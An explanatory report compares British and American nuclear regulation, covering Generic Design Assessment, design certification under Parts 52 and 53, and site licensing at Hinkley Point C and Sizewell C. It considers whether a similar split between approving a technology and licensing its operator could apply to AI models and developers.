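# Approving the technology and licensing the operator: nuclear practice and its use for AI models and developers

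## Two questions a regulator can ask: is the technology safe, and is the operator fit?

Before a new reactor can run, nuclear regulators in the United Kingdom and the United States must decide whether the reactor is safe enough and whether the company that will build and run it is fit to do so. Regulators used to assess both for each plant individually. Both countries now also let a reactor designer submit a design for separate review, sometimes before anyone has picked a site or set up a company to own the plant.

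A *technology approval* is a regulator's finding that a design or product is acceptable, made without deciding who will run it. An *operator licence* lets a named organisation carry out a hazardous activity once the regulator has judged the organisation fit. A government could require either or both for advanced AI, since it can examine a trained system and the organisation that trains and runs it.

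### One reactor and the parties around it

For example, Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, uses the UK EPR reactor. The French companies EDF and AREVA put the reactor's design through a British assessment from 2007 to 2012. A separate company, NNB GenCo, sought the site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Great Britain's nuclear safety and security regulator. ONR's *NNB Genco*, an assessment report for licensing, reviews the company's arrangements for showing that the site was suitable and for preparing the next issue of its pre-construction safety report. NNB GenCo now holds the licence. Another company, Sizewell C Limited, holds the licence for Sizewell C in Suffolk, which uses the same type of reactor.

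If NNB GenCo sold its station, the reactor's design would be as safe as before, but the buyer could not take over the licence. Under *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a site licence belongs to one named company on one defined site and cannot be transferred. The buyer would have to apply for its own, and ONR would expect it to keep most of the existing staff at first, because they hold the expertise.

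The *vendor* designs and sells the reactor. The *requesting party* submits a design for Generic Design Assessment (GDA), the voluntary British process for assessing a reactor design before or alongside an application to build it at a particular site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) explains that the requesting party is normally the vendor, but may be a consortium that includes the vendor. The requesting party writes the generic safety case (the documented argument, with evidence, that the plant would be safe), answers the regulators' questions about it and pays their costs, but GDA does not give it the right to build anything.

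The *applicant* is the company that wants the site licence. It answers for its own directors, staff, management arrangements, finances and rights over the land. It need not be fully competent when it applies, but it needs a credible plan to become so before ONR grants the licence. Once licensed, it becomes the *licensee* and answers for everything on the site, including compliance with the 36 standard conditions that ONR attaches to a licence. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 also makes it strictly liable for nuclear damage, so a claimant does not have to prove fault.

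A project must satisfy other bodies besides the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) of new nuclear power stations* lists what a proposed operator must obtain: the site licence and a further consent to begin nuclear construction, environmental permits, and planning permission. In the United States, the nuclear regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

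The vendor and the licensee can be closely connected companies. EDF, which helped take the UK EPR through its assessment, has also been the majority owner of the licensee, NNB GenCo. British practice therefore requires the licensee to be a separate legal person that makes its own safety decisions. The Office for Nuclear Regulation wants the licensee to be the "controlling mind" on the site, free of undue interference from its parent company and with enough money to meet its legal obligations.

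### What each permission is worth

A successful full GDA ends in a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which states ONR's confidence that the design could be built and operated safely and securely on a British site within an assumed range of site conditions. The confirmation is not legally binding and does not guarantee that a later licence application will succeed. A site licence is legally required to install or operate a reactor, but it does not allow a new licensee to start work on the reactor buildings straight away. ONR sets *hold points*, stages that the licensee may not pass without its permission. The first usually comes before the licensee pours the first concrete that matters for nuclear safety.

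British sources differ somewhat on how separate the two questions are. In the slides *Regulatory Requirements to support new nuclear build*, Exley (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) official then heading two design assessments, wrote that "ONR does not license the design." According to Exley, ONR can grant a licence before it has approved the design if it is confident that the design suits the site and that the company can build and operate it. ONR sounds stricter in its 2026 licensing guide, where it says it will not license a new power station unless the design meets British standards, and will turn away an applicant who has had no design review and does not plan an early one.

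The two accounts are more or less compatible if the design question can be answered in stages. GDA is a separate, voluntary procedure, but some scrutiny of the design is compulsory. If a company skips GDA, ONR examines the design during licensing, and the company carries a larger risk of delay.

### Why regulators pulled the questions apart

The United States moved first. Under its older rules, known as Part 50, a company obtained a construction permit and later an operating licence, supplying some important information at the first stage and more detail at the second. The regulator could therefore still be reviewing design details while the plant was being built. On 18 April 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued Part 52, which added separate approval of a site, certification of a standard design, and a combined licence to build and operate, while keeping the older route open.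 *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007), a later revision of those rules, gives their original aims as settling safety and environmental issues early and making plants safer and more reliable through standardisation. By January 2006 the NRC had certified four designs.

Britain followed in 2006. In early July, the Health and Safety Executive, which then housed the nuclear inspectorate, advised ministers on a possible role for "pre-licensing assessments" of reactor designs, according to FMLink's *HSE assesses risks of new and future energy sources* (2006). Days later, the Department of Trade and Industry's *The Energy Challenge* set out the conclusions of the government's Energy Review and promised guidance from the inspectorate by about the end of the year. The first generic design assessments (GDAs) began in 2007 with four designs. Two dropped out, and the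 assessment of the Westinghouse AP1000 finished only in 2017, after a pause of several years.

The engineering argument for the split is that a fault the regulator finds while the plant is still a proposal can be corrected with new drawings and analysis. The same correction is much harder after construction has begun or a manufacturer has made an expensive component. The Engineer's *Nuclear safety guidance published* reports a related point from the British regulators' guidance, which said they wanted to spend their effort when they had more influence over the design.

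Assessing the design separately also saves a regulator from reviewing the same cooling system each time when several companies want to build the same reactor in different places. Exley said that one GDA should be enough for a given technology, and that vendors of small modular reactors hope to sell many units to different operators, some of them new to electricity generation. A regulator that has already assessed the design can also concentrate on the company when it applies for a licence.

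According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK's energy review backs nuclear*, the British government intended private companies to make the investment decisions and bear the full cost of decommissioning and waste disposal. Such companies want to know whether a regulator will accept a reactor before they commit large sums to it. A foreign vendor can start GDA before a British operating company exists, so the process can remove some of that uncertainty before there is an operator to invest in.

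British experience so far only weakly supports the argument from repetition. Exley noted that, as of September 2024, the EPR was the only design to have gone from GDA to construction. Sizewell C is the only British case of a second operator adopting an assessed design, and the safety report NNB GenCo wrote for Hinkley Point C is more useful to it than the generic report regulators considered in about 2011. Much of the saving at the second site seems to come from copying the first, though one pair of stations is limited evidence. The case for early correction holds even if a company builds only one plant.

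### Responsibility stays with the licensee

A licensee that uses an approved design is still responsible for safety, because approval does not move that responsibility to the regulator or back to the vendor. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells requesting parties that the licensee remains responsible for nuclear safety and security, and the UK Government says licensees have primary responsibility for safety under UK law.

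A licensee must therefore have a *design authority*, a formally designated group inside the company that understands the design and the limits within which the plant can safely run. A company that left all understanding of its reactor with the vendor would not qualify. The vendor may lend the group expertise, but the licensee's design authority always has ultimate responsibility for the design on its site, and must control and approve any change to it.

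In GDA the regulator assesses a generic plant on a hypothetical site and checks only a sample of the detailed evidence. It also deliberately leaves some matters open because they depend on choices that only an operator can make. The licensee has to deal with the actual welds, the actual staff and anything that goes wrong during operation. ONR's acceptance of the design would therefore be a poor defence for a licensee to offer an inspector.

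The principle also protects the regulator. ONR is wary of taking immature designs into GDA, partly because it does not want to become part of the vendor's design process. If it helped design a plant, it would later be inspecting its own decisions.

The vendor still has legal duties under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Those who design, make, import or supply equipment have a duty to ensure that it is safe to use at work, and ONR can enforce this duty for items meant for nuclear sites.

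### Models, developers and deployers

The main difference on the AI side is that a frontier developer, meaning one that works on the most capable systems, usually designs, builds and operates the same system. It trains a model and then serves it to customers from computers that it owns or rents. In nuclear terms it is vendor and licensee at once. The rough counterparts are these:

| Nuclear power | AI | Where the likeness gives out |
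|---|---|---|
| Reactor design | *Model*: a trained system's weights, the numbers that training produces | A design is a set of documents. A model works as soon as training ends. |
| Surrounding plant, controls and procedures | *Scaffolding*: the software, tools and context management through which a model acts (a "harness" in benchmark testing) | Whoever runs the model can change its scaffolding in hours. |
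| Vendor | *Developer*: the organisation that trains the model | It usually runs the model too. |
| Licensee | *Deployer*: an organisation that runs or offers a model, whether or not it trained it | It is often the developer, and it has no fixed site. |

A model's developer is not always its only operator. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Others sell access to businesses that build products on it. In those cases one model has many deployers, and the nuclear argument against repeating the same technical examination applies fairly well. The argument is much weaker where a single company trains a model and keeps it to itself.

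The argument about fixing faults on paper applies less well to AI models. A regulator can assess a reactor design for four years without anyone being hurt, because the reactor has not been built. Developers learn much of what a model can do by running it, so the model already exists, and its developer is in some sense already operating it, before any regulator could finish an assessment. If that use is itself hazardous, the developer's fitness matters from the start, whereas in the nuclear sequence the question of fitness can wait until somebody wants a site.

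Combining the two roles also removes a check. A nuclear licensee has to understand what the vendor is selling and has its own reasons to find faults, since it will be liable for them. A developer that deploys its own model has no such buyer. But it also avoids losing knowledge in a handover, which is a real problem when a vendor passes a reactor to its operator.

ONR declines to assess part of a reactor design when the proposal leaves out systems it needs to see to reach a judgement. A regulator asked to approve a model's weights without the scaffolding, meaning the tools and safeguards around them, might fairly object on the same grounds.

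A government therefore has several options. It could require *model approval*, under which a regulator must accept a particular model before a stated use or release, and leave the choice of operator to the market. It could require a *developer licence*, under which a regulator judges an organisation before it trains or runs frontier models, then relies on it to decide which models are safe. It could require both separately, so that an organisation needs a licence as well as approval for each model. It could combine the two in one permission, much as ONR assesses the company and design together when an applicant has skipped GDA. Or it could require neither and rely on general law and developers' voluntary measures.

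## Approving a reactor design before its operator is known

A reactor designer that completes Generic Design Assessment (GDA) in Britain receives a statement of the regulator's opinion. In the United States, it can seek a *design certification*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues as a federal rule. The two procedures cover much of the same engineering, but an American certification binds the regulator more tightly and for longer.

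### Getting a design into GDA

Under ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), a reactor designer, called the requesting party, first applies to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The department considers whether the proposal fits government policy and whether the organisation has the finances, governance and staff to complete an assessment. If the department is satisfied, a minister asks ONR and the Environment Agency to assess the design. The regulators then decide for themselves whether to begin and, later, whether to continue.

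ONR also needs a signed cost-recovery agreement and confirmation that governments have exchanged any assurances they require before allowing exports of reactor information. It warns requesting parties that their own costs will be significantly higher than ONR's charges.

A recent entrant is Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor from the American company TerraPower. The department reviewed TerraPower's application and concluded that the design was ready, and the regulators started a three-step assessment in June 2026. According to ONR's *TerraPower Natrium 3 Step Generic Design Assessment starts*, ONR had already gained some familiarity with the design and a head start in assembling a team through discussions with the company in 2025. The discussions were part of ONR's early engagement scheme, which begins with a one-day meeting and can extend to a preliminary design review.

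### Step 1: agreeing what to assess

The Office for Nuclear Regulation adopted the current three steps in guidance published in October 2019. That guidance and the 2024 edition both give indicative times of 12 months for Step 1, 12 months for Step 2 and 24 months for Step 3, assuming that the requesting party supplies adequate documents on schedule. Under earlier versions of the process, the assessment of Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR ran from 2013 to 2017, and the assessment of CGN, EDF and GNI's UK HPR1000 ran from 2017 to 2022.

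Step 1, called *initiation*, is mostly preparation. The requesting party describes the design, reports what other regulators have concluded about it, and defines a *generic site envelope*, which is the set of local conditions the plant must be designed for, such as population density, earthquakes and extreme weather. ONR prefers an envelope wide enough to cover many possible sites. A requesting party may use the characteristics of one real site, but ONR would then have to check whether its conclusions hold at other sites.

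The requesting party also compares its documents with British expectations and agrees a plan for filling the gaps. The largest gaps for a foreign design are likely to concern security and the British duty to reduce risks to a level that is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in its technical guidance that a designer can often satisfy this duty by following established good practice. Where no such practice exists, the designer must keep adding safety measures until the money, time or trouble needed for the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Meeting a numerical limit is not enough if a further improvement is reasonably practicable. A design that fully complies with another country's detailed rules may therefore still lack the ALARP argument that ONR wants to see.

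The two sides must then agree the scope. ONR accepts only an assessment that it considers "meaningful", which depends on how complete the design is and how much of the plant the proposal includes. For a full plant design, the requesting party can go through all three steps and seek a Design Acceptance Confirmation. If the design is still conceptual, it can stop after Step 2. It could also submit one module of a multi-module plant, leaving out how the modules might affect one another. ONR might assess that module in detail, but would not issue a confirmation. It would decline to assess a single safety system on its own, such as a new control architecture.

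### Steps 2 and 3: from the argument to the evidence

In Step 2, the *fundamental assessment*, inspectors look for faults serious enough to rule out the design. They focus on the main safety and security claims and on the methods, codes and standards behind them. They work mainly from ONR's broad assessment principles and make limited use of its more detailed technical guides.

The requesting party also freezes the design at an agreed date, known as the *Design Reference Point*. After that, it must put any changes through a formal procedure and get ONR's agreement to include them. Otherwise, inspectors in different disciplines could be assessing slightly different versions of the design.

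In step 3, the *detailed assessment*, inspectors examine the evidence. They review the highest-level claims broadly, then sample in greater depth, mostly from areas where a weakness would be most serious. They may also sample less important areas, or areas where the risks appear least well controlled. ONR can commission its own calculations and research at the requesting party's expense. Sampling makes the assessment manageable and can reveal weaknesses that run through the whole safety case, but it can miss isolated errors.

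A full assessment normally covers 22 technical topics, including civil engineering, fuel, human factors, fire safety, severe accidents, security and decommissioning. ONR moves to the next step only when the work on every topic is satisfactory, since a change in one often affects others. Inspectors grade the possible problems they find, issuing a *Regulatory Query* to request information, a *Regulatory Observation* for a potential shortfall that needs new work, and a *Regulatory Issue* for a shortfall serious enough to prevent acceptance. ONR publishes the observations and issues with the requesting party's plans for resolving them. The requesting party must also publish its safety case online, without the commercially confidential and security-sensitive parts, and respond to comments.

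ONR does not apply ALARP to security, because analysts cannot assign a meaningful failure rate to an intelligent attacker who plans around the defences, as they can to a pump. Instead, the UK government defines the threat, and the requesting party has to show that the design can meet the required level of protection.

The first three completed assessments led to physical changes in the designs. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reports that requesting parties reduced the number of openings through important safety barriers, introduced self-closing or double doors, and thickened floor slabs to survive a dropped load. They also reduced how often, and how high, cranes would lift things. Many of these changes affect the concrete and the layout, which supports the case for correcting designs early, although ONR does not say how much money the changes saved or how much they reduced risk.

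### What the requesting party receives

If ONR is satisfied at the end of Step 3 of a full assessment, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC). If it is largely satisfied but significant problems remain, it can issue an *interim DAC* that lists those problems, which it calls GDA issues, but only if the requesting party has a credible plan for resolving each one. ONR would not consider allowing nuclear construction to start until every GDA issue is resolved. If ONR finds an unacceptable shortfall in the design or its safety case, it issues no DAC and publishes its conclusions. The requesting party can do more work and try again.

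An assessment with a narrower scope ends with a *GDA Statement*, which records what ONR examined, how confident it is and what still needs scrutiny. A requesting party that stops after Step 2 also receives a statement, and ONR would do the equivalent of Step 3 later for a particular site. For a full design, the Environment Agency issues its own decision, called a Statement of Design Acceptability.

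None of these outputs is legally binding, but a DAC has considerable practical value. ONR undertakes not to reassess, at the site stage, the parts of the safety and security cases it has already assessed, unless a design change affects them. The more significant matters that GDA leaves open pass to the future licensee as Assessment Findings.

The output lasts ten years, the same interval at which British licensees must review the safety of existing plants. If important new information appears during that time, ONR will consider whether the output is still valid. To renew it, the requesting party must review the design much as a licensee would review an operating plant, and may have to make improvements that have become reasonably practicable since the first assessment.

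### Certifying a design by rule in the United States

The American procedure is in Part 52 of the NRC's regulations, and its current text is under *Standard Design Certifications* in the eCFR, the online US Code of Federal Regulations. Any person may apply for certification without having a site or a customer.

The application must contain enough information for the Commission to reach a final conclusion on all safety questions about the design before certifying it. The applicant submits an essentially complete plant design. It may leave out site-specific parts, such as the cooling water intake, but it must supply a representative concept for them and state the requirements they must meet. The Commission can also require the applicant to finish detailed procurement or construction specifications and make them available for audit.

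The main document is a *final safety analysis report*. It describes the plant, its operating limits and the assumed site conditions, and analyses how the plant would behave in normal operation and in accidents. It includes a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of different accident sequences.

The applicant must assume that radioactive material has escaped from the reactor core into the containment building and calculate how much would leak out under the assumed weather conditions. A person on the boundary of the plant's exclusion area must not receive more than 25 rem (0.25 sieverts) in any two-hour period after the release begins. The same limit applies at the outer edge of a wider low-population zone for the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass.

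The applicant also proposes the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, known as *ITAAC*, that will later show whether a builder has followed the certified design. The certification includes these ITAAC.

The NRC reviews the application against its regulations. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of outside experts, reports on the parts that concern safety. The Commission then publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment and may hold a hearing. Before issuing the final rule, it must find, among other things, that the design meets the law and regulations, that the proposed ITAAC are sufficient, and that certification would not harm national security or public health and safety.

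### Finality

When a company applies for a licence to use a certified design, the NRC treats the matters resolved during certification as settled. Under this *finality* rule (10 CFR 52.63), an opponent of a particular plant cannot normally use the plant's licence hearing to reargue the safety of the certified design.

The Commission can still change the certified information, but it has to go through another rulemaking with public comment and find that the change does at least one of the following:

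- brings the design into compliance with the regulations that applied when the NRC certified it
- provides adequate protection of public health, safety or national security
- removes unnecessary regulatory burden while maintaining protection
- supplies design detail that the certification had left for later verification
- corrects a material error
- substantially increases safety, reliability or security at a justified cost
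- makes the certified information more standardised.

A change made in this way generally applies to every plant that uses the design. The Commission must meet a stricter test to impose a new requirement on a certified part of a single plant. The change must be needed to comply with the original regulations or to ensure adequate protection, and special circumstances must also exist. The Commission must consider whether those circumstances outweigh any loss of safety from making the plant less standard. A licensee can ask for an exemption, and may make some smaller departures from the design on its own.

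Even with finality, the NRC can act if it discovers that a certified reactor is dangerous, because adequate protection is always a ground for action. But finality makes it harder for the NRC to demand an improvement simply because a newer design is better. That predictability is valuable to investors, though it also means that some plants may lack a worthwhile improvement that fails the cost test.

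NRC design certifications last 40 years, up from 15 before an amendment published in July 2025, and renewals last 10 to 40 years. At renewal, the NRC starts from the regulations that applied when it first certified the design and can add requirements only on limited grounds. British renewal is more demanding in this respect, because the requesting party must consider what has become reasonably practicable since the original approval. The NRC still honours an expired certification in licence proceedings that began before the expiry date.

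### NuScale's certification

The NRC certified its first small modular reactor design in January 2023, when it published the final rule for a design by the American company NuScale Power. The plant has up to 12 modules, each producing about 50 megawatts of electricity. NuScale applied at the end of 2016, and NRC staff finished their main safety evaluation in August 2020. The remaining public and Commission stages took more than another two years.

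The Commission certified the design but left three points open: the design of some radiation shielding, possible leakage through a system that monitors gases in the containment, and the ability of the steam generator tubes to withstand certain oscillations in the flow of water and steam. A company applying for a licence to use the design must resolve these points, which lack finality until then. The arrangement resembles a British acceptance with open matters attached, although the rest of the certification has the force of a rule.

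By the time the certification took effect, NuScale was already seeking approval for a more powerful version with 77-megawatt modules, which NRC staff approved in May 2025. Finality applies only to the certified design, so it is of limited use to a company that has decided to sell a different one. This problem could recur for designers who seek approval before customers have told them what they want.

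### Part 53 and design approvals

In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, another licensing route, intended for a wider range of reactor types. It keeps the main features of design certification, according to eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals*. The Commission still certifies a design by rule, after public comment and advice from the Advisory Committee, and must still reach essentially the same findings. A certification lasts 40 years.

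To make its technical case under Part 52, an applicant works through many requirements that come from experience with water-cooled reactors, such as those for emergency core cooling. An applicant under Part 53 instead identifies the safety functions its reactor must perform, sets criteria for the features that perform them, and analyses whether they would work in normal operation and in accidents. It may support the case with a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination. The Part 53 approach should suit reactors cooled by sodium or gas, for which some of the older requirements make little sense.

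Part 53 also keeps Part 52's *standard design approval*, a lighter permission that NRC staff grant without a Commission rulemaking. It can cover a whole plant or a major portion of one, lasts 15 years and cannot be renewed. NRC staff and the Advisory Committee must rely on the approval in later reviews unless significant new information or another good reason justifies reopening it. The approval does not bind the Commission or its licensing boards, and does not commit the NRC to issuing a licence.

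A staff design approval resembles a British DAC more than a certification does, because it commits the technical reviewers to using their earlier work but does not bind the people who decide on the licence. A designer who chooses a staff approval over certification accepts less certainty in return for a shorter legal process.

The NRC can also certify a design after licensing a plant that uses it. An applicant for certification under Part 53 may refer to an operating licence or combined licence that the NRC has already issued for essentially the same plant, so a design that began as one company's project can later become a standard product.

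### The two approvals compared

The table compares a full GDA with certification under Part 52.

| | British GDA leading to a DAC | US design certification |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, with no binding legal status. ONR undertakes to reuse its assessment. | Voluntary to seek. Once issued, it is a federal rule that binds the NRC in later licence proceedings. |
| Who applies | A requesting party, normally the vendor, after a government readiness check | Any person, with or without a site or customer |
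| What is settled | ONR's confidence that the design could be built and run safely and securely within a generic site envelope | The safety matters resolved in the rule, for the stated site parameters |
| How it can be reopened | ONR reconsiders if new information or design changes affect the basis of its assessment | A new rulemaking on listed grounds, or a narrower order for one plant |
| How long it lasts | Ten years, with renewal after a review | 40 years, with renewals of 10 to 40 years |
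| What is left out | The real site, some manufacturers' detail and choices that belong to the operator | The real site, site-specific structures, and the operator's fitness and finances |

Neither system is clearly better. ONR can respond more easily when standards improve, but an investor has to trust it to honour its earlier judgement. The American rule gives investors firmer protection but makes a mistake in the original review harder to correct.

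### What regulators ask about the designer

Neither regulator can approve a design without learning something about the people who produced it, because a safety case depends on thousands of calculations that the regulator will not repeat. If the designer has poor controls over its work, the documents may describe a safer plant than the one it designed.

Before each new step of GDA, ONR holds a *readiness review*. It considers the quality and timeliness of the requesting party's previous submissions and whether the requesting party has enough capable staff for the next step. The requesting party must first carry out its own review, including some internal challenge. If ONR finds a serious deficiency in the organisation, it can refuse to proceed until the requesting party has corrected it.

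Management and quality assurance is also one of the 22 assessment topics. Inspectors examine who makes decisions, how the requesting party controls design changes, how it checks and approves safety documents, and whether its staff and contractors are competent. When several companies submit a design together, ONR wants to inspect all the relevant offices and the arrangements between them.

Part of the reason is practical. A DAC refers to a defined design and a defined set of documents, and a GDA can involve many thousands of documents in successive versions. The Office for Nuclear Regulation says it would find it very difficult to establish that these were consistent just before granting a DAC if it had not gained confidence in the requesting party's controls earlier in the process.

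Organisational evidence can also fill a gap in the technical evidence. Licensees and vendors often complete the detailed design of pumps, valves and cranes after GDA, so ONR's mechanical engineers cannot inspect all of it. They instead examine the requesting party's design process, reasoning that an adequate process will probably produce adequate detail later. This seems sensible, although the inference is weaker if a different organisation finishes the work.

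Problems in earlier assessments gave ONR reason to look closely. Many staff at overseas requesting parties did not understand British concepts such as ALARP, and their training was sometimes late or ineffective. Managers could not reliably tell whether the training had worked, so ONR's assessors discovered the weaknesses when they read the submissions, which caused delays. Some requesting parties also thought they could change small details after the design freeze without telling the regulators, as long as no document listed in the design reference changed.

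The NRC asks a narrower set of questions. Under section 52.47, the applicant must describe its technical qualifications and the quality assurance programme it applied to the design. Under section 52.54, the Commission must then find that the applicant is technically qualified and has implemented that programme. An application could fail on these grounds even if the reactor design appeared safe.

Section 52.46 requires a designer to meet only four of the general information requirements for a licence applicant: its name, its address, a description of its business, and the separation of any classified material from the rest of the application. The designer does not have to submit information on its ownership and foreign control, or show that it has the money to build and operate a plant. This makes sense, since certification does not authorise it to build or operate one.

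When a requesting party enters GDA, the British government asks about its finances only to avoid committing regulators to an assessment that the company cannot afford to finish. A company that can pay for GDA might still be unable to fund a power station, and its licensee would face a separate examination.

The designer's competence can still matter after the design is approved. Under Part 53, as published in the eCFR, the NRC will normally consider a licence application that uses a certified design only if the organisation that sponsored the certification supplies the design. Any other supplier must show that it is qualified. The certification rule is public, so having a copy does not show that a company can engineer the reactor correctly.

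### Britain's two-year target

In May 2026 the British regulators (ONR, the Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales) announced an updated framework for assessing reactor designs and a policy on using foreign regulators' judgements. ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* describes both as a response to the government's wish to deploy new reactors faster. The regulators aim to complete a design assessment within two years and say their safety standards will stay the same.

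The two years exclude Step 1, initiation. ONR explains that this step involves no assessment of the design and that its length depends partly on how well prepared the requesting party is. It will become a separate activity with flexible timing, and can run alongside early engagement. The planned reduction is therefore one third, from the 36 months previously allowed for Steps 2 and 3. Comparing two years with the old four-year total would exaggerate the reduction, because that total included Step 1.

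The regulators expect to save time partly by admitting better-prepared designs. They are strengthening the entry criteria for Steps 2 and 3, and want a stable design and a full set of documents at the start of each assessment. Late documents or major design changes will still cause delays. Some work may move to the period before the assessment starts, so the total time from first contact to decision would be a better measure of success than the two-year figure alone.

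Some designs may not be able to meet the target. In its 2024 guidance, ONR judged that the time for a full GDA could be cut by at most 50 per cent, depending on how mature the design was and whether a comparable regulator had already assessed it. It expected fewer opportunities to speed up the assessment of a novel reactor whose supporting evidence was still incomplete. Even a two-year assessment that began when the regulators announced the target would not end until 2028.

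The regulators also want to use the same assessment whether or not a company goes through GDA. Before granting a site licence, ONR needs broadly the same confidence in a design as Step 2 of GDA requires, and before nuclear construction begins, it needs the same information as Step 3 requires. Guidance due by spring 2027 will combine GDA and early engagement in one framework. The three regulators plan to issue a joint decision on whether a design is acceptable.

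### Using another country's design review

The new policy on foreign judgements follows agreements between Britain and the United States, but also covers work with other regulators. It builds on the practice described in ONR's 2024 guidance, under which a requesting party can submit documents it wrote for another regulator, with an analysis of where they fall short of British expectations. The guidance also allows ONR to use the other regulator's conclusions if ONR has access to the reasoning behind them.

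Several ordinary obstacles can make it harder for ONR to use a foreign regulator's review. Some regulators do not publish their assessments, or publish them with much of the content removed. The requesting party may have altered the reactor since the foreign review, or may propose to build it differently in Britain. The foreign regulator may have disbanded its team, leaving few people who can explain the original decision. ONR may also need an information-sharing agreement and export licences before the two regulators can discuss the design.

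Two regulators can avoid some of these difficulties by assessing a design at the same time. They then have to coordinate their schedules and make sure the plants they are assessing are similar enough. One may also be dealing with the vendor and the other with a utility that wants to build at a particular site.

Regulators can use another country's finding about a reactor design more easily than its finding about an operator, because much of the design finding concerns physical facts. A pressure vessel made the same way is as strong in Britain as in the United States. Regulators can exchange calculations and test results, and compare the earthquakes and weather assumed in the design with those at a new site. A finding about an operator concerns one company's staff, management and resources under one country's laws, and it may become outdated when the company loses important people or changes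 hands.

American law reflects this difference to some extent. Under Part 53 any person may submit a standard design to the NRC for approval, so the NRC can approve a foreign company's design even if it could not license that company as the operator. A foreign-controlled company is ineligible for a licence unless it comes from one of the countries named in the rule and the Commission finds that licensing it would not harm national security or public health and safety.

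National differences still matter when regulators assess designs. The NRC certified Westinghouse's AP1000 in early 2006, but Britain's Generic Design Assessment (GDA) of it, which included a long pause, lasted until 2017. Requesting parties that started with the American two-tier ranking of equipment by importance to safety had to change their methods the most in GDA. A foreign review may provide good evidence about how equipment behaves without fully showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It also cannot establish that a design is secure against a threat that the UK government defines.

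ONR must also make its own decision, because the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty to which the UK is a party, leaves each country responsible for judging the safety of its own facilities. Even when ONR relies heavily on a foreign assessment, it expects the requesting party to have an established organisation in the UK whose staff understand British requirements and can explain why the evidence supports building the reactor there. A foreign regulator's approval of the engineering does not show that the requesting party has such a team.

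## Judging the organisation that will run the reactor

A company that wants to run an accepted reactor design in Britain must still show the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that it can control the reactor. The ONR assesses three things in a site licence application: the company's capability and resources, the proposed installation and its safety case, and the site. A Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC) helps only with the safety case.

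ONR set out these requirements in the November 2021 edition of its licensing guide, which inspectors used at Sizewell C. ONR issued a new edition in April 2026. According to ONR's *Comprehensive changes made to nuclear licensing regime guidance* (2026), the new guide takes account of current government policy and the recommendations of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a review set up by the government, so some details may differ for a company applying now.

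### What the applicant must show

An applicant can get a licence before it has finished the safety case for the plant. It submits a *site justification report* showing that the ground, the local population, and hazards such as earthquakes and floods are compatible with the proposed reactor. Inspectors consider whether emergency services could carry out countermeasures, possibly including evacuation, around nearby schools and hospitals. The applicant must also have full rights of access to the land and control over it, usually by owning or leasing it.

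The applicant then has to show how it will comply with the 36 licence conditions. ONR has used a nearly identical set at every site for about 30 years. Most of them set a goal and leave the licensee to write its own arrangements for meeting it. Condition 12, for example, covers suitably qualified and experienced staff, condition 17 management systems, and condition 36 organisational capability. At the time of licensing, ONR expects fully developed arrangements only for work that is under way or about to start, such as design and procurement. It also expects a programme for developing the rest.

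*Organisational capability* means the structure, people, competence, governance and resources a company needs to control a hazard. The applicant describes these in a safety management prospectus and a company manual. It also prepares a *nuclear baseline*, which identifies the posts that can affect nuclear safety and shows that the company has enough competent people to fill them. Before ONR grants the licence, the company must be ready to take control of the design, the safety case and safety-related purchasing, although its workforce can grow later.

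Contractors will do much of this work, so the applicant must be an *intelligent customer*, with enough expertise of its own to specify the work, oversee it and judge whether to accept the result. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects this of small licensees in particular, because they buy in more of what they need. If an applicant depends heavily on others, inspectors may look further into its suppliers or parent body than they would for a large company.

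A parent company may set strategy and monitor performance, but ONR's guide limits its control over the licensee. The licensee must be able to shut the plant down without asking its parent. The parent must not deprive the licensee of the money it needs for safety, or remove skilled staff without agreed replacements. The parent's representatives should not dominate the licensee's board.

The directors have personal reasons to take the board's role seriously. If a company commits a health and safety offence with a director's consent, or because of a director's neglect, prosecutors can charge the director as well. The penalties include fines and, in some cases, prison.

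ONR relies on government for some judgements about the applicant. Ministers approve the applicant's insurance for nuclear liability and its plan for funding decommissioning, and ONR asks the relevant government department about the applicant's financial standing. This means a regulator with engineers and safety inspectors does not need to become expert in corporate finance, but the applicant has to satisfy more than one body.

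### The evidence at Sizewell C

NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd, since renamed Sizewell C Limited, applied for a licence on 30 June 2020. It planned to build two UK EPR reactors in Suffolk by copying the design under construction at Hinkley Point C, changing only what the site required. It also planned to adapt Hinkley's management arrangements and use most of the same suppliers. When inspectors assessed the company in early 2022, about 250 people were working on the project.

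*Organisational Capability assessment of an application by NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd* (ONR, 2022) covers ten topics, including governance, training, safety culture and independent assurance. Under each topic, ONR's assessors looked at the company's policies, people and written procedures, then checked whether staff were following the procedures and whether the results were adequate. The last two checks matter most for predicting conduct, because a new company can copy good procedures from an older one, as this company did.

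To assess governance, inspectors read board papers and committee rules, and interviewed board members about their relationship with the company's owner. A year earlier, in February 2021, ONR had raised a formal issue because the executives did not share a clear understanding of the project's business model. In response, the company strengthened its senior team with new directors for safety and assurance, technical matters and commercial matters. Its board approved a paper on how the company would operate, and ONR closed the issue that July.

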